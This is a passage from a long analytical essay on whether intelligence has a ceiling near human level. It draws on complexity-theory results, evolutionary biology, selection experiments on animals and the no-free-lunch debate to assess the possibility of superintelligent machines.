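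That result concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. Choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them together gives one product. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible choice. The determinant, from linear algebra, is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. Those signs allow the determinant to be calculated quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to calculate the permanent. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no number of additions and multiplications polynomial in n is enough, which is known as VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and theorists saw it as an easier problem to try first.

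Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026). Within a month, AI systems had disproved one conjectured limit and proved another. The proof of Valiant's conjecture gives sceptics some support, since it means no superintelligence will ever find a polynomial-size formula for the permanent.

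It is less clear how much this limit rules out. Anthropic proved that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e raised to a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), which is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. If the multiple is 1, the theorem rules out methods that use fewer than about half a million operations on a grid with 1,000 rows. Using each of the grid's million numbers once would already take more than that. The best known methods take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The true minimum may well be closer to the second figure, but the theorem doesn't show it. Hardness proofs can have the same defect as the ETH algorithms, because they settle how a problem behaves at enormous sizes but show almost nothing about the sizes people meet in practice.

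P versus NP was still open at the end of November. Zhang quotes the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade as saying that solving it will need new mathematical methods. But Basu and Sabin report that Aaronson wrote on his blog that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Such a proof would do little for the limit argument. It would remove the "if" from step 2, at least for worst cases and very large sizes. The travelling salesman problem would then provably have no polynomial-time method. The same has been known of generalised chess since 1981, and that has not prevented machines from playing chess far better than people.

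### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

The results so far concern puzzles and games, but in 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, with Olivia Guest and colleagues, published a theorem about AI itself. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* argues that training on data cannot produce a system with human-like or human-level cognition, because the learning problem is intractable. If so, the AI systems that companies are likely to build soon can only be decoys, which look like human minds but are not.

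In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and as many samples of human behaviour as the method needs. Each sample consists of a situation and something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program of limited size that behaves suitably in new situations, but the program only has to do slightly better than picking a behaviour at random.

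The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. In that problem, someone supplies a stream of questions with answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The difficulty is to tell which. If the engineer had a fast learning method, there would be an easy way to find out:

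1. Treat the questions as situations and the answers as behaviour, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the program that comes out on fresh questions.
3. If it does better than guessing, a short program must exist that gets every answer right. If not, none does.

The engineer could therefore use random choices to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. Their result is conditional, like those on the travelling salesman problem, but few experts would object to it for that reason.

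Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data, meaning which situations come up and which behaviours go with them. In the first step above, the questions and answers come from an arbitrary hard problem. The proof calls them "situations" and "behaviour", but they need not resemble anything a person would do. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data. A conclusion about AI would also require showing that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

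This objection seems to me decisive, and a simple substitution shows why.

The proof doesn't use any facts about people. If we replaced situations with pictures of handwritten digits, and behaviour with the names of those digits, the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to read handwritten digits. But banks have used machines that learned to read the digits on cheques since the 1990s.

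Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. First, it would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough for mathematicians to check whether the resulting data are hard to learn from. Second, every real learning system has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. For example, an image-recognition network may treat a cat as the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Such a bias makes the system worse at learning some imaginable kinds of data but much better at learning the kinds that occur in practice. A theorem about all learning methods on all data does not account for this advantage.

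Some human behaviour could be too hard for either a machine or another person to learn to predict. People can follow almost any rule, so someone could answer every question by applying a secret code, and no fast method could learn to predict the answers from examples. A defender of the theorem could cite this as a hard case, but failing it wouldn't make a machine less human-like than people who don't know the code, since they would fail too.

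The theorem's low standard also counts against its conclusion. Almost no random string of letters is a sensible reply to a question, so a program that gives sensible replies even occasionally does far better than chance. Language models easily meet that standard in the conversations people actually have with them. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ordinary conversation is only a small part of human behaviour, and that a decoy might do well on it. They would then need to say which other situations are hard, and the proof doesn't identify any.

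Even a repaired version of the theorem would be an odd basis for a useful limit on superintelligence, because it would show that machines cannot learn to imitate people, and a machine can far exceed people at a task without imitating them. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and from games against itself, with no examples of human play.

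## What natural selection favours instead of maximal intelligence

Step 3 of the limit argument still needs evidence that people are close to the ceiling. Biology might seem to provide it. Nervous systems have been evolving for more than 500 million years, and the human brain is the most capable one we know of, so if much greater intelligence were possible, perhaps some animal would have it by now.

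A gene spreads when its carriers leave more surviving descendants than other animals do. Intelligence can help with that, since a clever animal may find more food or avoid more predators, but a brain also uses food and takes time to grow. A gene for greater intelligence therefore spreads only if its benefits add more descendants than the extra food and growing time take away. Intelligence stops rising at the level where a further increase would lose as many descendants as it gained, and that level may be far below the highest one that biology allows.

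### Where selection stops

A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Let x be an animal's intelligence on an imaginary scale, where 100 is the most that any brain could achieve. Suppose the benefit is 12√x extra surviving offspring per hundred adults, so that each step up the scale helps less than the one before. Suppose also that every step costs the same number of offspring, c. The net benefit is then

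N(x) = 12√x − c·x

It is greatest where the marginal benefit, 6/√x, equals the marginal cost, c. That happens at x = (6/c)².

If c is 2, the best level for reproduction is 9. Going from 8 to 9 gains the animal 2.06 offspring and loses it 2, but going from 9 to 10 gains only 1.95 for the same loss. An animal with the maximum intelligence of 100 would do far worse, since its brain would add 120 offspring and take away 200.

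| Intelligence | Benefit | Net benefit if c = 2 | Net benefit if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 36 | **18** | 27 |
| 16 | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| 36 | 72 | 0 | **36** |
| 64 | 96 | −32 | 32 |
| 100 | 120 | −80 | 20 |

Suppose that food becomes easier to find and c falls to 1. The best level rises from 9 to 36, although the limits of biology have not changed. If c fell to 0.6, the best level would be 100. The size of the increase depends on the benefit curve I chose, and nobody knows the real curve for any animal. With a logarithmic curve, halving c would only double the best level.

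A sceptic could accept this reasoning but propose a different benefit curve, one that follows the same formula up to an intelligence level of 9 and then stays at 36 because greater intelligence is no further use. The best level is still 9 when c is 2, but it now stays at 9 when c falls to 1. So the fact that intelligence stopped rising at some level does not show whether more intelligence would have been useful but required too many resources, or would have been useless. Only the first explanation supports the evolution argument.

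Biologists face the same ambiguity with other animals. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the genetic variation to produce it, or the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits.

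### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, as Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). Kilogram for kilogram, that is about 12 times as much as the rest of the body. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70 per cent of the energy a resting body needs. A species that can't find more food can therefore evolve a bigger brain only if another organ shrinks or it uses less energy on something else. Bats that hunt in open air, where navigation is easy and food needs are high, have relatively small brains.

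A newborn's brain uses an even larger share of its energy, about 60 per cent, which has to come from the mother. The mother's birth canal also limits the size of the baby's head, and walking upright limits the size of the birth canal. The brain could grow more after birth instead, but a longer childhood raises the chance of dying before having children. If 2 per cent of young people die each year and a bigger brain delays adulthood by five years, nearly 10 per cent fewer will live to reach it, and the survivors will need about 11 per cent more children each to make up for the loss.

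If a brain doubles in length, width and height, it has eight times the volume, but signals must also travel twice as far. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so keeping the delay the same means doubling the diameter. Each fibre is then twice as long and has four times the cross-section, so it takes up eight times the space, and the larger brain has room for only as many of these fibres as the smaller one. Fibres without a sheath would each need 32 times the space, because their speed rises only with the square root of diameter.

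Real brains avoid much of this problem by keeping most connections short. Thinner fibres would also save space, but they are noisier. Nerve signals depend on tiny pores that sometimes open at random. In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated that in a fibre thinner than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, one pore opening by chance can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in animals are about that size.

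A sceptic can fairly argue from these last two drawbacks that a brain made of nerve cells has a limit that extra food would not remove. (Machines have no nerve cells, and *What the evolution argument shows about machines* discusses whether that helps them.) But size is only one influence on intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, so size accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation.

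### Breeding animals to learn better

Selection experiments can test part of the evolution argument. If breeders can make a species learn better within a few generations, its natural learning ability was below the highest its biology allowed. If the improved animals also do worse at something else, better learning involves a trade-off.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg, bred fruit flies for better learning. They let the flies lay eggs on two kinds of food, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same foods without the quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had never been bitter. A fly therefore had more descendants if it remembered which food to avoid. After about 15 generations, the selected populations were clearly better at this than ordinary flies. In at least one set of populations, the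 improvement carried over to a test that involved a different behaviour and a different sense.

In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of these populations competed less well for food than the larvae of control flies. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies selected for learning also had lives 15 per cent shorter on average. They then tested other populations that had been selected for long life. Young flies from these populations learned almost 40 per cent worse than young control flies, though the difference disappeared with age. Since the link appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be a chance feature of one set of flies.

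The larvae's poor ability to compete is a more plausible reason than the shorter lifespan for why wild flies don't learn better. Competing poorly can kill a fly before it reproduces, while few wild flies die of old age. Burger and colleagues found no effect on how many eggs survived to adulthood, how fast the flies developed or how well they resisted drying out. Better learning evidently harms flies in some ways, but nobody has compared the total harm with the benefits in the wild.

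Results from other species are mixed:

- **Wasps.** Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, selected parasitoid wasps, whose young grow inside other insects, for fast learning. The fast learners lived as long as control wasps, stored as much fat and laid as many eggs. But when the selection stopped, their learning slowly fell back towards the ordinary level, which suggests a small hidden cost.
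- **Roundworms.** Males selected for learning smells were less active and survived less well, but fathered more offspring, according to a summary of earlier experiments in *The quick are the dead* (Madden and colleagues, 2018).
- **Pheasants.** Madden and colleagues did not breed their birds for learning. They tested pheasants and then released them, and found that birds that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer in the wild.

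The wasp result is less of a problem for the cost-benefit model than it looks. With c = 2, the net benefit to an animal at level 10 is only about 0.3 per cent lower than at level 9. This difference is enough to bring a large population back to level 9 over many generations, but few laboratory experiments could detect it. The model is therefore also hard to refute, since its defenders can always appeal to a disadvantage too small to measure.

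Guppies give the most direct evidence about brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues at Uppsala University set up three separate breeding stocks from descendants of wild Trinidadian fish. In each stock, they bred one line for large brains and another for small brains, relative to body size. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* reports that by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

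In the first results, published in 2013, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a test of learning about numbers. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer young, as one would expect if brains and guts compete for the same energy.

Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, disputed whether the test showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013), and later experiments have supported it only in part. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues reported that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But in the reversal test, where fish had to keep relearning which choice led to food, brain size did not predict the strategies of 96 females. A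 bigger brain seems to help guppies with some tasks and not others, so these experiments are weak evidence about general intelligence.

The guppies are better evidence on whether brains stopped evolving to be larger because of the drawbacks or because extra size was no longer useful. Madden and colleagues note that the large-brained guppies survived better when they lived with predators, so at least for these fish, a brain larger than the natural size still had benefits. Together with the smaller broods, this is consistent with drawbacks having limited brain size.

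None of these experiments shows how far intelligence could go. Burger and colleagues conclude that species from fruit flies to rats "have not used their evolutionary potential with respect to learning ability", but the experiments have so far produced only modest improvements within a species. They also can't show that people have as much room for improvement as flies do.

### Selection on human beings

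Geneticists can't run such an experiment on people, but they can look for traces of selection in human DNA. They usually do this with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants associated with a trait in people today.

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ancient DNA so far. The researchers analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, and tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection almost certainly acted, compared with 21 in a similar study two years earlier.

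Over the past 10,000 years, the average score for genetic variants now associated with higher intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for variants associated with more years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the increase happened more than 2,000 years ago. To check whether unnoticed differences between populations had produced the schooling result, the researchers repeated the test using the variants' effects measured in East Asia and found the same trend.

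This may not mean that natural selection was making people cleverer until quite recently. Nobody took tests or went to school for most of that period. The variants overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on people's metabolism. Akbari and colleagues also found no sign of selection on brain volume. Dutchen (2026) says in a summary of the study for Harvard, *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*, that it is not yet clear why each gene was an advantage at the time.

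In Iceland, selection has recently gone the other way, against genetic variants associated with more schooling. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated a genetic score for schooling for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who became mothers did so about seven months later. The difference in number of children comes from early parenthood, and it disappears if one leaves out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger.

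Even among women who left school at the minimum age, those with higher scores had fewer children, so longer schooling does not fully explain the link. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

The measured decline is 0.038 IQ points per decade. The score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on schooling, so the researchers estimate that the full effect could be 0.30 points per decade, if the unmeasured part behaves in the same way. Average test results rose about ten times as fast as this estimated decline, by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, probably because of changes in schooling and living conditions.

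The Icelandic score is falling about 16 times as fast as the ancient one rose, and at that rate it would cancel 10,000 years of increase in little more than 600 years. This ratio is only approximate because the two studies used different scores. The decline also may not last. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites registers from four Nordic countries in which the link between education and number of children ran in opposite directions for men and women.

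The Icelandic study is the clearest human example of the evolution argument's main premise. Genetic variants associated with more schooling and higher test scores became rarer in a rich, well-educated country because their carriers had children later. This shows what selection favours but not how intelligent a person could be, so a sceptic who thinks people are already near the ceiling could accept both studies' results.

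### How a designer could do better than evolution

Even if selection is not directed at intelligence, evolved organs are hard to improve. Bostrom and Sandberg take this objection seriously in *The Wisdom of Nature*, which is about drugs and genetic changes for people. They propose that anyone who wants to enhance the human body should first ask why we haven't already evolved the change if it is such a good idea. They accept three kinds of answer.

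**Changed trade-offs.** The human body evolved for conditions that no longer apply. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but people in rich countries can easily eat a little more. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit on the size of a baby's head. In the model, c has fallen, and evolution has not had time to respond. A designer could therefore move the brain closer to its new optimum without being better at design than evolution, much as a mechanic can fit winter tyres without being able to build a car.

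People have goals other than leaving more descendants, as their use of contraception shows. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of mathematical ability, which someone might value for its own sake or for the career it makes possible, even if it led to fewer children. A designer who wants intelligence can choose changes that natural selection would eliminate because they reduce reproduction.

**Paths that evolution cannot take.** Cells can't make titanium bones or high-performance silicon chips. Evolution also works in small steps, so it can't reach improvements whose intermediate stages are harmful, while an engineer can skip those stages. Removing the appendix entirely would probably have helped our ancestors, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection keeps it from shrinking.

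Evolution can also be slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation which raises reproduction by 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population. Akbari and colleagues found that the variants under selection had a typical advantage of 0.86 per cent. Such a variant would take about 27,000 years to spread that far by the same formula, more than twice the time since farming began.

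These answers support the possibility of superintelligence to different degrees. Changed trade-offs probably allow only moderate improvements, since they involve adjusting a brain that already works. Different goals allow larger improvements, but having them doesn't mean the designer knows how to build a more intelligent system. The strongest case comes from paths that evolution can't take, because a designer with new materials may not be limited by the brain's energy supply or the size of the birth canal.

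Bostrom and Sandberg's question can also give reason to doubt an enhancement. If nobody can explain why a seemingly useful change has not evolved, they advise suspecting a hidden drawback, such as a serious side effect. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the paper, likewise begins from the observation that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. Their argument therefore gives some grounds for doubting particular proposals, but none for thinking that human intelligence is the maximum.

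### The first species to build a civilisation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. He argues that we hold this position because we reached it first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

Suppose a species needs some minimum level of intelligence to develop farming, writing and science. Our ancestors' intelligence rose gradually over millions of years, so they must have passed through the levels just below that minimum. Once they reached it, civilisation developed within thousands of years, which is too short for evolution to raise their intelligence much further. The people who built the first cities should therefore have been only slightly above the minimum, and they lived only about 200 generations ago.

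The weakest step is the assumption that civilisation began soon after people became intelligent enough for it. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, soon after the last ice age ended, and arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. Separate populations are unlikely to have all reached the same mental threshold at about the same time. A warmer, more stable climate is a better explanation, perhaps together with knowledge built up over many generations. If so, people may have been intelligent enough for civilisation 100,000 years or more before it began, and their intelligence could have risen some way above the minimum in that time.

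That weakens Bostrom's conclusion, but it doesn't show that we are near the maximum. A sceptic would still have to explain why evolution stopped close to the maximum in the first species that built a civilisation, when food, birth and childhood had constrained it all along. One possible explanation is that the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation is close to the maximum, because a mind that can use language and writing can in time work out anything that a greater mind could. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out, since it places us near the bottom of the range without showing how wide the range is.

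## What the evolution argument shows about machines

Natural selection favours brains that are worth the food they require, so a sceptic can't treat 500 million years of evolution as evidence that people are near the ceiling of intelligence. But the evolution argument doesn't show how high that ceiling is. Similarly, a cheap family car is poor evidence of how fast a car could go, because its makers were trying to keep the price down. Knowing this doesn't tell us whether the fastest possible car would reach 300 kilometres an hour or 1,000.

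The argument is also about brains, and it helps the case for superintelligent machines only if they are free of whatever held brains back.

### Limits that machines escape

Most of the drawbacks of a large brain come from having a body that has to eat, be born and grow up.

| Limit | In a person | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | The brain runs on about 20 watts | A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains |
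| Size | The head has to fit through the birth canal | A computer can fill a building, or several |
| Signal speed | About 100 metres a second in fast nerve fibres | About 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre |
| Lifespan | Most of what people know dies with them | The system's memory can move to new hardware |
| Copying | Every child starts learning from the beginning | A copy has everything the original learned |

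Computers avoid the problem that larger brains have with delays because their signals travel faster. A signal moving at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. In that time light travels 300 kilometres through a glass fibre, so a computer as wide as Belgium could have the same end-to-end delay, ignoring the time spent in switches.

Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems can take in several books in seconds, and that their owners can pause them for any length of time and restart them. All these advantages grow as hardware improves.

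Escaping a limit may also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep general ideas because they communicate slowly. Someone who can pass on only a few words a second has to work out what matters. Machines that exchange huge amounts of raw data have less need for such ideas and might never form them. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human ideas, at least to some degree, but nobody knows whether this fully solves the problem.

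Removing these limits also helps only if they, and not a lack of any use for more intelligence, were what stopped brains from improving.

### Limits that remain

Machines have to obey the same physics as brains. For example, Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a device running on 20 watts, about the power a brain uses, could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate puts the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The gap could be much smaller than these figures suggest, because the brain estimate is very uncertain and one operation may erase many bits. However, a data centre can use far more than 20 watts.

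The theorems of complexity theory also apply to every machine. No amount of electricity will produce a program that solves the halting problem.

The need for data may be the most important limit in practice. In the Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) mockingly calls the belief that thinking alone can solve scientific problems "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could work out how the body ages just by reading the existing literature, and that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the processes in those cells. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

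That last claim goes too far, because a better mind can learn more from the same data. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, but Johannes Kepler discovered from those measurements that planets move in ellipses. However, no amount of thought about Brahe's measurements could have revealed what the planets are made of. Genewein and colleagues note that the theoretical agent AIXI sets an upper bound on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments. Nobody has measured how far below that bound people are.

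### A different argument from evolution

Some writers argue that human-level AI must be feasible because, if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do it too. This differs from the evolution argument, which relies on what natural selection did not select for rather than on what evolution achieved.

In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a problem with the feasibility argument. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, all intelligent observers would live on those planets and see a history in which evolution succeeded. They would see the same thing if intelligence evolved on every second planet. Our existence is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain outcomes leave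 anyone to observe them.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that avoids this bias, such as the timing of major steps in evolution and abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows developed problem-solving skills separately from our ancestors, and people could have existed even if neither had. They concluded that such evidence removes some or all of the difficulty, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

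The evolution argument largely avoids the problem. Its main premise is about what natural selection favours, which biologists can test on flies and fish. The selection effect guarantees only that observers are intelligent enough to ask the question, and it gives no reason to expect them to be as intelligent as possible.

### Peaks that evolution can't reach

The evolution argument usually assumes that natural selection produces animals close to the best available design for reproducing. *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Artem Kaznatcheev, Genetics, 2019) uses complexity theory to show that even this can be false.

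Biologists picture evolution as a climb across a fitness landscape. Suppose a species has n genes, each with two variants, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. The height of each combination is its fitness, or how well its carriers reproduce. A mutation in one gene moves the species one step. If every possible step leads downhill, the species is on a local peak, although there may be higher peaks elsewhere. Biologists had long assumed that natural selection quickly reaches a local peak and worried mainly about how a species could leave a low one.

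Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, gives an example with six genes and a single peak. The peak is two uphill steps from the start. But if the fittest available mutation spreads each time, the species takes a winding route of 14 steps. Adding two more genes makes it walk a path of the old length, change both new genes, and then walk a path of the old length again. The number of steps therefore rises from 14 to 30, then to 62, and in general is

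2^(n/2 + 1) − 2

With 120 genes, the species needs about 2.3 billion billion steps. At one step a second, that would take more than five times the age of the universe.

The example works only if the fittest mutation always wins, since a luckier species could take the short route. Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) covers luckier species too. The proof starts from a logic puzzle in which each condition involves two variables and is worth a set number of points. The goal is to find values for the variables such that changing any one of them wouldn't raise the score. Kaznatcheev turns the variables into genes and the points into fitness, so each uphill path in the puzzle matches one in the landscape. Theorists already knew of puzzles in which every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. In the matching landscapes,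 a species that starts at one of those points can't reach a peak in a reasonable time, even if it gets the ideal mutation every time.

This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but a broader version does. The broader version applies to any process that runs in polynomial time, including one that sometimes goes downhill. It assumes that some problems of finding a local peak can't be solved in polynomial time, a conjecture written FP ≠ PLS. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) confirms that the long uphill paths would exist even if this conjecture were false. According to *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026), the broader version holds even for landscapes in which genes interact only in pairs.

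Nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev mentions two yeast genes as possible examples, one of each kind. Researchers tested 981 single mutations in one gene and found none fitter than the natural version, so it seems to be on a peak. In the other, 2 of 207 single mutations were clearly fitter. Kaznatcheev also suggests that hard landscapes could explain why the fitness of *E. coli* bacteria keeps rising in a long-running experiment, but accepts that future work might find no hard landscapes in nature.

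If the brain evolved on a hard landscape, it may not even be the best nearby design for reproduction, let alone for intelligence. This strengthens the evolution argument, but the broader theorem also applies to engineers, who can't count on finding a peak either.

A species or engineer that never reaches a peak can always find another improvement, and on hard landscapes the improvements shrink slowly. Suppose step t raises fitness by a fraction 1/t, so that the first step adds 100 per cent, the second 50 per cent and the third 33 per cent. This is roughly the pattern that Kaznatcheev finds on some hard landscapes. After 1,000 steps, fitness is 1,001 times its starting level. If the gains shrank exponentially instead, with step t adding a fraction e^(−t), the total gain would never exceed 68 per cent. In the first case, computational hardness makes the peak difficult to reach but still allows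 large gains.

### Does the same hardness stop engineers?

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, use complexity theory to challenge a common explanation of how people make decisions. Choosing the best possible action is intractable in general, yet people act sensibly. According to several theories, we rely on fast, evolved mechanisms, such as simple rules of thumb or specialised mental modules. Rich and colleagues reply that finding the right fast mechanism is itself intractable, so these theories only move the difficulty from the mind to evolution.

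They define the task using a set of situations, a set of actions, and a score for how well each action suits each situation. Evolution must find a decision mechanism of a given kind whose average score reaches some minimum, which need not be high.

The proof uses a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. The solver gets a list of items and some groups of three, and has to pick groups that together include every item exactly once. With items 1 to 6 and the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is the first and last groups. Small cases are easy, but the general problem is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a set of situations, actions and scores, so that a good enough mechanism exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A process that could quickly find good mechanisms for every environment could therefore be used to solve these puzzles quickly.

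They argue that random mutation and cultural evolution don't avoid this problem, because randomised methods face the same limits. If they are right, no engineer or superintelligence could have a fast method for designing good minds for every possible environment.

The words "every possible environment" matter as much here as in van Rooij's later theorem about learning to imitate people. (Van Rooij is also an author of this paper.) The environments in the proof come from arbitrary puzzles, while evolution only had to deal with the actual world. Since people exist, either our world was not one of the hard cases or evolution was extremely lucky. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is somehow "friendly", meaning that its tasks tend to be solvable.

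The theorem gives no reason to expect the hard cases of designing intelligence to begin just above the human level, although they might.

The paper also proves, surprisingly, that a mechanism that compares every possible action and picks the best is easy to evolve, because a short program can do it. But this program takes far too long to run. Work can therefore move from designing a mind to running it. Rich and colleagues think evolution probably did only part of this work, with minds working out many of their own strategies. Engineers already divide the work this way, for example when they let a program such as AlphaGo Zero discover good play for itself. Machines also have much more power available for the work done while they run.

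### The objection that no intelligence is general

Kelly rejects the idea that minds can be ranked. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which people can't, and calculators are better than anyone at arithmetic. According to Kelly, human intelligence is one specialised kind among millions, and a mind that tries to do everything will lose to specialists, as a Swiss army knife does to proper tools. He also asks of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

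The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this argument by comparing minds with organisms. No animal could be the fittest in every environment, because it would have to survive heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks intelligence involves similar trade-offs. He and François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

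The theorem concerns searches. Take a finite number of places to look and a finite number of values that each place might contain, and count every possible arrangement of values equally. Any two methods that never look in the same place twice will then perform equally well on average. In symbols,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where the sums run over every arrangement f, a and b are the two methods, m is the number of places they have looked in, and d is any particular sequence of values they might have found.

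An example with three boxes shows why. If each box may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements, and any method that opens two boxes will find at least one coin in exactly six of them. Now suppose there are always two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Opening the middle box first always finds a coin, while opening the left box first finds one on the first try only half the time. One method can be better than another when some arrangements are more likely than others.

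Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this the centre of MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The real world is far from a random draw of all possible problems, because its future resembles its past. He illustrates the point with a rule for predicting coin flips that goes back to Bayes and Laplace. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

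(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads in a row, for example, the chance of tails is 1/6. The rule doesn't assume in advance that the coin favours either side.

On a thousand flips with 500 heads, the rule does slightly worse than always predicting 50 per cent, giving the sequence about one twenty-fifth of the probability. On a thousand heads in a row, it gives a probability about 10²⁹⁸ times higher. There is no free lunch, because the rule takes probability away from the many balanced sequences to give it to the few lopsided ones. But in a world that contains biased coins, the rule gives up very little compared with what it can gain.

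Yudkowsky concludes that generality comes in degrees. A person can also notice that a coin alternates between heads and tails, which the rule can't, and a better reasoner could notice patterns that people miss. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence expresses the same idea mathematically. The no-free-lunch theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, so no method does better than another on average. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and AIXI then scores highest on average, though not in every environment. A sceptic can still find some support in the difficulty of approximating AIXI, since Genewein and colleagues note that simple brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

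The sceptic's use of the theorem also has the same flaw as the roundworm's argument about mazes. If the theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people being more intelligent than worms, because people do no better than worms when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Chollet also makes an argument that doesn't need the theorem. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, because it is built to control hands and a human mouth. Yudkowsky replies that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes, and that they have walked on the Moon, though nothing in their evolution prepared them for it. Chollet could fairly answer that reaching the Moon took a large organisation and centuries of accumulated science, rather than a single brain. But a machine could start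 with much of that science too, since people have written it down.

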